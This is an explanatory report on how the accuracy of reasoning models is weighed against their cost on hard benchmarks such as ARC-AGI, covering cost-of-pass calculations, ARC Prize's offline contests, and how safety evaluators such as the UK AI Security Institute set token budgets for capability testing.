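# Cost and accuracy in the evaluation of reasoning models on hard benchmarks

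## What a reasoning model's answer costs and how cost is set against accuracy

A large language model is a program that reads and produces text in units called tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, in which it tries an approach, checks it and may abandon it. The customer also pays for the tokens in these steps, often without seeing them. On a hard question, the reasoning tokens can outnumber those in the answer many times over.

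Evaluators compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with known right answers. In the simplest case, a model's score is the share of tasks it gets right. A reasoning model's score depends heavily on how much it writes before answering, which developers now let users adjust. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with five levels of "reasoning effort": none, low, medium, high and xhigh. The model is the same at every level, but it generally reasons for longer at the higher ones. GPT-5.5 can therefore have five scores on one benchmark, each with its own cost. When a company publishes only one score, it is usually from the top of the range. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), for example, gives results at xhigh.

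A preview of OpenAI's o3 model in late 2024 was an early and extreme case. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the puzzle benchmark of that name, o3 scored 76% on the benchmark's predecessor at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. Either score is a fair measure of o3's performance if it is reported with its cost.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model the task, keeps its history and passes on its actions. The harness does little when the model answers a puzzle in one reply, but on a task that takes hundreds of steps it can affect the score more than the effort setting does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same benchmark with two different harnesses.

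### What the benchmarks ask for

The longest public record of scores with costs comes from the ARC-AGI series. The researcher François Chollet devised the first version in 2019. ARC Prize, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop in 2024, now runs the series and tests commercial models on it.

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows the test-taker a few pairs of coloured grids, with one unstated rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. An easy rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce its partner, with every cell correct. Grids run up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell takes one of ten values. The tasks require no knowledge of facts or language. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, says that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and that between them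 they solved every one. Language models did badly for years. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, base models grew 50,000-fold with little progress until late 2024. Top scores are now close to the maximum, and OpenAI lists 95.0% for GPT-5.5 and 98.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format and makes the rules harder to find. In some tasks a symbol stands for something beyond its shape, so a small pattern in a corner might serve as a key to the rest of the grid. Others combine several interacting rules, or have a rule that applies differently depending on context. ARC Prize also removed tasks that had proved vulnerable to brute-force search, and tested the candidates on more than 400 members of the public in San Diego. Each task in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two people within two attempts, so each is within reach of some ordinary people, though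 an ordinary person would not necessarily solve them all. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a set of 120 unpublished tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the December 2026 competition passed 85% on a separate hidden set, on which the previous year's winner had scored 24%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the question-and-answer format with 135 small turn-based games. The games come without instructions, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The player has to press buttons, watch what changes, work out the goal, and carry what it learns from each level to the next. A player can make progress by luck, but that progress doesn't last. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions even though it misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character. The next level required the real mechanic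 of pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. It scored 2.04% on that game. Over the whole hidden set, Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%.

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs compared with people, so those scores are not simple pass rates. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If the baseline for a level is 40 actions, a model that finishes it in 80 is half as efficient as the median finisher and loses credit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort and in the more favourable harness, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, presumably in part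 because people who got stuck on a level don't count towards its baseline.

The ARC-AGI-3 score already includes a measure of efficiency, because it counts the actions a player takes and so reflects how much experience of the game the player needed. But it does not count reasoning tokens. A model can write 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it presses one button, and its action count goes up by only one. The cost of that reasoning therefore still has to be reported alongside the score.

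Two other benchmarks help check whether patterns in ARC-AGI hold elsewhere. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and GPT-5.5 scores 93.6% on it. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that range from hard undergraduate work to research level. GPT-5.5 scores 51.7% on its three lower tiers and 35.4% on the top one.

### From tokens to cost per task

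Providers quote three prices, usually per million tokens. Input tokens are what the model reads. Cached tokens are input that the provider has already processed for an earlier request and kept, which it sells at a discount. Output tokens are what the model writes, reasoning included. The cost per task of a benchmark run is then

$$\text{cost per task} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all attempts}}\left(p_{\text{in}}\,T_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{cache}}\,T_{\text{cache}} + p_{\text{out}}\,T_{\text{out}}\right)$$

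where *N* is the number of tasks, each *T* is a count of tokens in one attempt, and each *p* is the price of one such token. The sum covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, and *N* counts every task, solved or not.

GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For a hypothetical grid puzzle of 6,000 tokens, attempted twice with 25,000 output tokens each time, the input would cost 3 cents on the first attempt and 0.3 cents on the second if the provider has cached it. The output would cost $1.50 in total. Almost all of the cost comes from reasoning, which is why the effort setting changes the price so much.

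This isn't true of every benchmark. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs models through an index of ten evaluations, several of which have the model work through long jobs in many steps. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* puts the total bill for that Anthropic model at $8,708, with 260 million output tokens at $20 per million. Output therefore accounts for about $5,200, or 60%, and most of the rest presumably went on input, since an agent that takes many steps has to keep rereading its own history. (The company's figure of $5.98 per task is a weighted average over the ten evaluations, so it isn't simply the total divided by the number of tasks.)

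ARC Prize calculates the cost of ARC-AGI runs from retail prices, the published rates any customer would pay, regardless of what it costs the provider to run the model. It often tests a model at several effort levels but runs each level only once. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, tasks for which a model produces no output count as wrong. The testing policy also caps a run at $10,000, or about $83 per task for 120 tasks. The cap evidently has exceptions, because the GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

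### GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, worked through

A model's cost-accuracy curve shows its score on the vertical axis and its cost per task on the horizontal axis, with a line joining the points for each effort level. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows a curve for each reasoning model it has tested at several levels, and the curves typically flatten as reasoning time increases.

Reported ARC-AGI-2 results cover four of GPT-5.5's five levels. The highest score, 85.0% at $1.87 per task, also appears in *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, and OpenAI lists the same score without a cost. The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

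| Effort | Score | Cost per task | Price of each added point | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 33.0% | $0.35 | 1.1 cents | $1.06 |
| medium | 70.4% | $0.86 | 1.4 cents | $1.22 |
| high | 83.3% | $1.45 | 4.6 cents | $1.74 |
| xhigh | 85.0% | $1.87 | 24.7 cents | $2.20 |

The price of each added point is the increase in cost per task over the row above, divided by the increase in percentage points. Low effort is compared with spending nothing. Going from low to medium adds 37.4 points for 51 cents per task. Going from high to xhigh adds 1.7 points for 42 cents, so each point costs about 18 times as much. Over all 120 tasks, that last step costs about $50 more and solves two more tasks, at roughly $25 each.

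Cost per solved task is the cost per task divided by the score. It is also an estimate of what evaluators call the cost-of-pass, the expected spending needed to get one correct answer. Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the buyer keeps trying until one succeeds. The first attempt always happens, the second happens with probability 1 − *p*, the third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. These add up to 1/*p* attempts on average, so

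$$\text{cost-of-pass} = \frac{c}{p}$$

An attempt here means one whole try at an ARC-AGI task, including both permitted guesses. At low effort, GPT-5.5 would need about three attempts per success on average, at a total cost of $1.06. At xhigh, it would need fewer than 1.2, at a total cost of $2.20.

Low effort is therefore the best setting by cost-of-pass, and xhigh is the worst. The price of added points leads to a different choice, which depends on how much a solved task is worth. Suppose a buyer gets one try at each task and gains $3 from each one solved. An added point is then worth 3 cents per task, so the buyer should choose medium, because going from low to medium costs 1.4 cents a point and going on to high costs 4.6 cents a point. If a solved task is worth $10, the buyer should choose high. Only a buyer who gains more than about $25 from a solved task should choose xhigh.

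The disagreement comes from different assumptions about retries. Cost-of-pass depends, among other things, on the buyer being able to recognise a correct answer at almost no cost. This is realistic for a computer program that comes with tests, but much less so for a grid puzzle whose rule the buyer hasn't been told. If all the assumptions behind cost-of-pass did hold, there would be no reason to use xhigh on these puzzles, because repeated tries at low effort would eventually solve every one at half the price per solution.

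The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again than its overall failure rate implies. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a results page for a cheap model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in July 2026, provides some direct evidence of this by showing whether the model passed each task at each of three effort levels. Of the first thirty public ARC-AGI-2 tasks listed, the model solved 11 at all three levels and failed 9 at all three. Given its pass rates on those thirty tasks (11 at low effort and 18 at each of the others), independence would predict about 4 and 3. The runs used different settings rather than repeating one, so this isn't a clean test, but the gap is large. If GPT-5.5 at low effort always solved a third of the tasks and never solved the rest, a second try would never help, and the true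 cost-of-pass for most tasks would be infinite. Reality lies somewhere between that extreme and the formula, so $1.06 is a lower bound on the average cost of solving every task by retrying at low effort.

The last row of the table calls for some caution. On the same thirty tasks, DeepSeek's model solved three at maximum effort that it missed at high effort, and three at high effort that it missed at maximum. If GPT-5.5's results vary similarly, its net difference of two tasks out of 120 between high and xhigh, from a single run at each level, could easily be luck. Each point gained between those levels might really cost 8 cents, or there might be no real gain. The gain of about 15 tasks from medium to high is less likely to be luck.

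### Comparing different models

A buyer choosing among several systems can begin by discarding any that another system dominates. One system dominates another if it scores at least as well, costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The systems that nothing dominates make up the Pareto frontier. When GPT-5.5 came out, the ARC-AGI-2 leader was Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, with 84.6% at $13.62 per task. GPT-5.5 at xhigh beat it by less than half a point, a negligible difference, but cost about a seventh as much. A ranking by score alone would have shown the two nearly tied, but GPT-5.5 dominated Deep Think, which was therefore no longer on the frontier.

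Three months later, part of GPT-5.5's own curve was also dominated, by DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. At maximum effort, DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% at $0.04 per task, according to ARC Prize, while GPT-5.5 at low effort cost nearly nine times as much and solved about half as many tasks. DeepSeek's cost per solved task, between 6 and 7 cents, is also lower than that of every GPT-5.5 setting. It does not dominate GPT-5.5 at medium, high or xhigh effort, because they all score higher, and a buyer who needs 80% can't get it from DeepSeek's model in one try at any of its three tested settings.

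Being on the frontier is still a fairly weak reason to choose a system. Among the systems just mentioned, GPT-5.5 at medium effort is on the frontier because no cheaper one matches its score of 70.4%. But a buyer could send a random 58% of tasks to GPT-5.5 at high effort and the rest to DeepSeek's model. The average cost would be the same as for GPT-5.5 at medium effort, 86 cents per task, and the expected score would be about 74%.

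## The view that a score should be judged with its cost

In 2019, before there were reasoning models, François Chollet argued that a score means little without its inputs, in the paper that introduced the first ARC puzzles. He wanted to know what intelligence is and how to measure it, and money became part of the argument later.

### Efficiency as a definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that high skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because its developers can write the solution into the program or train it on so many examples that it rarely meets anything new. A person who plays chess well was not born knowing the game and did not see that many examples, so they must have learned it with some general ability that they could have used for other things, which a chess program does not need.

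He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Schematically, each task contributes

$$\text{Expectation}\left[\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

Priors are what the system knows about the task before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Chollet measured both against the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program the untrained system already supplies, and experience is the share the training data could add, step by step.

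Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write, given the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. In Chollet's example, two points on a line are labelled, −0.75 as "false" and 0.15 as "true". The very short rule "true if positive" fits both. If −0.1 then turns out to be "true", the rule fails and needs rewriting, so the task has some generalization difficulty. A system with the solution built in scores badly on Chollet's measure for two reasons. Its priors raise the denominator, and it has little generalization left to do, which lowers the numerator.

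No one can compute these quantities, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program for a task. The ARC puzzles are a workable substitute. They require only a few kinds of knowledge that people seem to have from birth (about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry), and each task gives only a handful of examples, which limits the solver's experience.

The formula does not include cost per task, and Chollet discussed computation, time and energy separately. Cost is still relevant because computation is another way to gain skill. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a paper on their entry in the 2026 ARC contest, note that brute force with unlimited resources could solve any task without intelligence. This was a real problem for ARC-AGI-1, because a computer can generate huge numbers of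 small grid-changing programs and keep whichever ones reproduce the example pairs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), such basic enumeration could reach scores of up to 50% years before GPT-4o reached 5%. A score of 50% reported without its cost could therefore come from an intelligent system or from one that tried a great many programs. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost on the grounds that "true intelligence isn't just about solving problems, but solving them efficiently".

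Cost in dollars only loosely matches Chollet's definition of intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and treats this as validation of Chollet's framework. The gap is a good reason to report cost, but it comes from an analysis of cost against performance, and cost per task leaves out what the developer spent before the test, which is the source of most priors and experience. A company could train a model on millions of grid puzzles and then answer new ones for a cent each, so the model would do very well on cost per task but poorly by Chollet's definition.

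A few small projects avoid this problem because their price includes the training. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles. The 67 cents covered the whole run. This is much closer to what Chollet had in mind than a large commercial model with a low price, though the score is also much lower.

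### Accuracy that anyone can buy

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) makes a practical argument for judging a score with its cost, one that doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. Asking a language model the same question repeatedly raises accuracy, especially when a program can check the answers. For example, AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, solved close to 0% of problems with one try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. If evaluators rank systems by accuracy alone, developers can climb the ranking by paying for more tries, and they have good reason to do so.

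Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three published agents on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The agents used elaborate methods to debug their code, search through alternatives or reflect on their mistakes. The researchers compared them with three deliberately simple baselines. The first retried up to five times if the code failed the example tests. The second, called "warming", did the same but increased the randomness slightly with each retry. The third started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

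The best published agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Two of the three agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. None of the papers proposing these agents reported cost as a headline result, and the researchers knew of no paper that compared a new agent with these baselines on HumanEval. So the field had credited planning and reflection with gains that might have come from extra tries.

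Kapoor and colleagues conclude that evaluators must control for cost even if nobody cares about the money. This seems to be the most robust argument for the view, because cost is then a variable to control, as in any experiment. If one system has had fifty times as many attempts as another, comparing their scores can't show which design is better.

The experiment is limited because HumanEval's problems are easy and come with tests, and the researchers accepted that the elaborate methods might be worth their cost on harder programming tasks. They recommended dollars as a measure for buyers but advised against them for scientific comparisons of models, because prices fall over time and large providers have economies of scale. For those comparisons, they recommended measures such as computation. ARC Prize goes against this advice by using retail prices to support claims about intelligence.

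Later evidence suggests that the waste wasn't limited to HumanEval. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier for only one of nine benchmarks, and that on average fewer than a third of the models tested were on it. In one comparison, cost differed ninefold while accuracy differed by two percentage points.

### The o3-preview test

In December 2024, after testing a preview of OpenAI's o3, ARC Prize began requiring its results to include cost. At OpenAI's direction, it had run the model at two levels of computation. The model made 6 separate attempts, or samples, per task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher, and the system settled on its answers from these attempts. The test covered 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 400 public ones.

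| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score, hidden tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score, public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per hidden task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per hidden task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Retail cost per hidden task | $27 | $4,560 |

(ARC Prize has revised these costs as OpenAI published new prices, which is why they are lower than the estimates in its *ARC-AGI-2* paper.)

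The larger run used about 172 times as much computation and gained 11.8 points on the hidden tasks. Both runs averaged roughly 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computation went into making far more attempts, not longer ones. At the listed prices, the larger run cost about $453,000 more and solved about 12 more tasks, or roughly $38,000 for each additional task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task for the same kind of puzzle.

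The 75.7% run was within the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard and took first place, while the 87.5% run far exceeded the limit. ARC Prize announced in the same post that efficiency was "now a required metric when reporting performance" and that it would start with dollar cost until the industry found something better.

ARC Prize still described o3 as a genuine breakthrough, and said that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to these scores. It also saw the 87.5% from the expensive run as evidence that more computation improves performance on novel tasks, at least up to that level. So ARC Prize, which made cost reporting compulsory, thought the run had shown something about the model, but wanted readers to see its cost as well. The same post reports that a large ensemble of cheap entries from the offline ARC contest could by then score 81% on a different hidden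 set. This is another reason to report costs, because without them 81% and 87.5% look like similar achievements.

### Cost-of-pass and the price of an expert

The model o3-preview cost more than a person, which raises the question of how to compare people and models on one scale. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure from the previous section, cost per attempt divided by the chance of success, and built a research programme around it. They borrowed the idea from the economics of production, where an efficient producer makes a given output, in this case one correct answer, at the lowest possible cost.

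The cost-of-pass framework calculates a cost for each problem separately and includes a human expert alongside the models. The expert's cost is a suitable hourly wage multiplied by the time the problem takes, and the framework assumes that the expert is nearly always right. The "frontier cost-of-pass" for a problem is the lowest cost-of-pass among the models and the expert. If no model can solve the problem, it equals the expert's cost.

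Judging scores with their costs can favour the more expensive model, because failures also cost money. Suppose an expert charges $15 per problem. Model A costs 10 cents per attempt, always solves eight problems out of ten, and never solves the other two. Model B costs $1 per attempt and solves all ten. A buyer who needs all ten answers pays $1 per problem with B. A buyer who has only A must send two problems straight to the expert, and pays $3.08 per problem on average. Dividing average cost by average score leaves out the expert's fee, so A looks eight times cheaper than B, at 12.5 cents per correct answer against $1.

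The results of Erol and colleagues, who tested models from 2024 and early 2025, follow this pattern. The prices below are for one correct answer when the buyer has the named model and an expert to fall back on.

| | Two-digit addition | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (small) | $0.00005 | $18.58 | $15.33 |
| GPT-4o (large) | $0.0023 | $14.07 | $14.01 |
| o1 (reasoning) | $0.019 | $8.07 | $2.85 |

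For addition, o1 costs about 400 times as much as the small model without improving the results. On AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, it cuts the price to less than a fifth, presumably because the buyer hires the expert much less often. Across all the models tested, having reasoning models available cut the frontier cost of an AIME problem by 81%, compared with 0.1% for large models without special reasoning training.

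These prices are somewhat optimistic. Taking the lowest price for each problem assumes that the buyer knows in advance which supplier is cheapest, and in practice the buyer would waste some money finding out. It is also generous to assume that the expert is nearly perfect on graduate-level science.

A more serious limitation affects one of the best-known findings. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. With three or four votes, it brought no economic gain on any of their six datasets. This sounds like strong evidence that buying accuracy through repetition is wasteful, but the result follows from the definition of cost-of-pass. Let each sample cost *c* and be right with probability *p*. A vote of *k* samples costs *kc*. It can only be right if at least one sample is right, and the chance of that is at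 most *kp*. So

$$\text{cost-of-pass of the vote} \ge \frac{kc}{kp} = \frac{c}{p}$$

which is the cost-of-pass of a single sample. Voting can never win on this measure, whatever the model or the problem. A buyer who can recognise a correct answer, as cost-of-pass assumes, has no use for a vote. Voting helps people who can't check, such as ARC test-takers, so cost-of-pass would undervalue o3-preview's 1,024 samples even though they were extremely expensive.

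### The offline contests

The best evidence for the view comes from ARC Prize's annual contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit their code, which then runs for a limited time on limited hardware with no internet connection. This prevents them from calling a commercial model such as GPT or Claude, or raising their scores by spending more on the test.

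The winning team in the 2025 ARC Prize contest, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at about $0.20 per task. ARC Prize (2025) compared this with the best commercial results it had verified, which were 37.6% at $2.20 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% at about $30 for Poetiq's system, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. NVARC had the lowest cost per solved task, at about 83 cents compared with $5.85 for Opus 4.5 and $56 for Poetiq's system, but it failed about three-quarters of the tasks. ARC Prize judged that better engineering would close the accuracy gap, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new science and ideas.

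Entrants closed both gaps within a year. As Faisal reports, Yi-Chia Chen, under the team name Fields Model, won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on the private tasks. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives this score and says that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. In April, GPT-5.5 had scored 85.0% on a different hidden set at $1.87 per task.

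*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes in detail how a 2026 entry fitted within the limits. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which is separate from the private ranking that decides the prizes. It ran for twelve hours on four L4s, modest data-centre graphics processors. If a run covers 240 hidden tasks, the number Case and Danger give, each task gets about 12 minutes of one processor's time. At an assumed rent of $1 per processor-hour, each task costs about 20 cents, the same as in 2025.

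The system's language model, an open Qwen model, has 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At the usual 16 bits each, they would fill about 350 gigabytes, but four L4 GPUs have only 96 gigabytes of memory in total. Frieder's team shrank the model in two ways. Models of this type contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so the team removed some of the experts ("pruning"). They then coarsely rounded the remaining experts' parameters to three bits each ("quantization") and trained the compressed model to make up for the lost accuracy.

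Several copies of the model then worked as coding agents, each writing programs to transform the grids and testing them in its own workspace. Another agent inspected the solutions and revised the answers. This is still search, but it is fairly selective because the model proposes programs that look plausible and learns from the tests. The team also sped up generation by training a small helper model to draft tokens ahead of the main one. Frieder credits the score to the combination rather than to any single component.

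A similar system from the same team scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using one graphics processor for nine hours. That probably cost a few tens of dollars at most. GPT-6 Astra's runs on the benchmark cost at least $17,000, and its best score in the less favourable harness was 62.7%. The comparison is rough, since the hidden games probably differ and Frieder's team built its system for the contest.

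This is strong evidence that a budget needn't hold scores down, but weaker evidence that the budget caused the progress. Frieder's entry relied on a large open model, and the 20 cents doesn't include what someone else paid to train it. Commercial prices also fell steeply without any contest. By July, DeepSeek's V4 Flash could score 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for 4 cents per task. The smaller entries are clearer evidence. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, above the previous year's winning score on the private one.

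Case and Danger went further and used no neural network. Their program scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. That is about a fortieth of a cent per solved task, far less than any language model mentioned so far. Ranking systems by cost per solved task would therefore put this program first, even though it fails 87% of the tasks. The Grand Prize avoids this problem by requiring a score of at least 85% within a fixed budget.

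### Whether a budget rewards engineering for one test

Critics can object that a tight budget and a large cash prize encourage people to engineer for one test. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that winning Kaggle models are often too specialised to use on real versions of the problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, raises a related worry that a definition tied this closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. Frieder's list of ingredients partly supports the objection, since it includes faster token generation, which is useful but isn't a discovery about reasoning. A time limit rewards speed because a system that runs twice as fast can test twice as many programs.

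The contest's defenders reply that the test tasks are hidden and the winning code is open. ARC Prize's 2026 rules require entrants to publish their code under a permissive licence before they receive an official private score. Every ARC task also has its own rule, so a system can't succeed by storing answers. But a system can still specialise in the format, and a program built to find rules in small coloured grids might be useless elsewhere. Open code at least lets other people check for this and reuse whatever is more general. In 2026, for example, Case and Danger combined their program with NVARC's 2025 solution and raised the score to 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

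Some evidence suggests that the methods also work on other kinds of problems. Chen's team and Tufa Labs took the top two places in both 2026 contests, one on grid puzzles and the other on games. Case and Danger adapted their program to recover known differential equations from noisy data in physics, the life sciences and business. These results count against the narrowest version of the objection, that the winners can solve only coloured grids. They don't settle the broader version, since ARC-AGI-3 comes from the same designers and still requires the player to discover hidden rules. The winning code is public, so critics could adapt it to problems outside the ARC series and measure how well it still performs.

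## The view that evaluators should measure what a model can do at any price

A contest with a fixed budget shows what a system can do for that money, but not what it could do for a thousand times as much. Some evaluators, especially those who test models for dangerous abilities, care more about the latter. They would rather waste money than risk missing an ability by spending too little, so they prefer to keep spending until the score stops rising.

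Benchmark budgets are also often tiny compared with the cost of human labour. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr gives the example of WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. The benchmark's author estimates that each would probably take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour, but an AI agent's run costs at most a few dollars. A model that does worse than a person under these conditions may do so only because too little was spent on it.

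### Expensive now, cheaper later

As the cost per token falls, many people may soon be able to afford abilities that are now prohibitively expensive, and an expensive result can give an early view of them. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives this as one reason to measure performance at large budgets.

A score can become cheaper to reach because the same model gets cheaper to run or because a newer model does the same work for less. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that more efficient low-level code cut serving costs by 20%. On ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek's V4 Flash needed 4 cents per task to beat the score that had cost Poetiq's system about $30 the year before. An evaluator who had ignored Poetiq's result because of its price would have had less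 warning of DeepSeek's.

The argument supports running expensive tests, but it also supports publishing what they cost, because readers can't tell from scores alone how far a result is from everyday use. A result at $30 per task is presumably closer than one at $4,560 per task, the price of o3-preview's larger run on ARC-AGI-1.

### Upper bounds on danger

A company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know the most harm someone could do with it. A well-funded criminal group won't stop at the evaluator's token limit if spending a little more would work. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may have run out of tokens rather than lacked the ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, compares the usual limits to testing a human expert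 under severe time pressure.

A test that limits how many tokens a model can use gives only a lower bound on its ability, but people deciding whether to release the model need an upper bound. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That difference could put the model above a threshold that matters for judging its risk.

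OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes an attempt to rule out Critical, the company's highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI gave its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, a large amount of computation and days at a time to look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. The model found some credible leads but never built a complete working attack. Its failure after days of searching is much better evidence of a limit than a failure after an hour would have been.

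Even so, the card describes OpenAI's evaluations as "a lower bound for potential capabilities", since longer runs or a different harness might bring out more. A month later, in an update on the same models, OpenAI wrote that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Strictly speaking, the first description is right, because maximum effort is only the highest setting the company tests, and a customer can run the model many times and keep the best attempt. OpenAI partly allowed for this with GPT-5.5 by separately testing a "Pro" setting, which applies parallel computation to the same model, in cases where it thought the setting could change the risks.

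### How safety evaluators set token budgets

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published tests of models released by the end of November 2025. They used some of their private cyber tasks and set much higher limits than usual, with 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. AISI also has a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model it tested could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

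Larger token budgets also raise the time horizons AISI uses to track progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that it has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, AISI estimates a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across the past year's models is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it probably extends a fitted curve beyond the data, since AISI gives the longest task in its cyber suite as 12 hours. Still, only a very large error would erase a sevenfold difference.

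These tests were cheaper than "any price" suggests. The average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and every run cost less than $60. At that rate, running each of the 71 tasks in AISI's suite five times would cost about $3,600, well below ARC Prize's usual cap of $10,000.

McFadyen and colleagues then checked whether the pattern held outside cybersecurity. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 100 tasks from each of five other benchmarks. They ran every task five times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and five times without it. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget that published tests typically use.

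| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

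The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so its gain is between one and two problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small mostly because the starting budget was already large. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is small, but raising it more than 600-fold had almost no effect.

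The scoring was also generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and on the benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, one correct submission earned full credit, even in the condition where the model never learned which answer was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in that condition, scores fell on most benchmarks. This leniency matters a lot for a hard chemistry question, where someone still has to pick the right answer from the submissions, but little for a cyberattack, because it is easy to see whether the attack worked.

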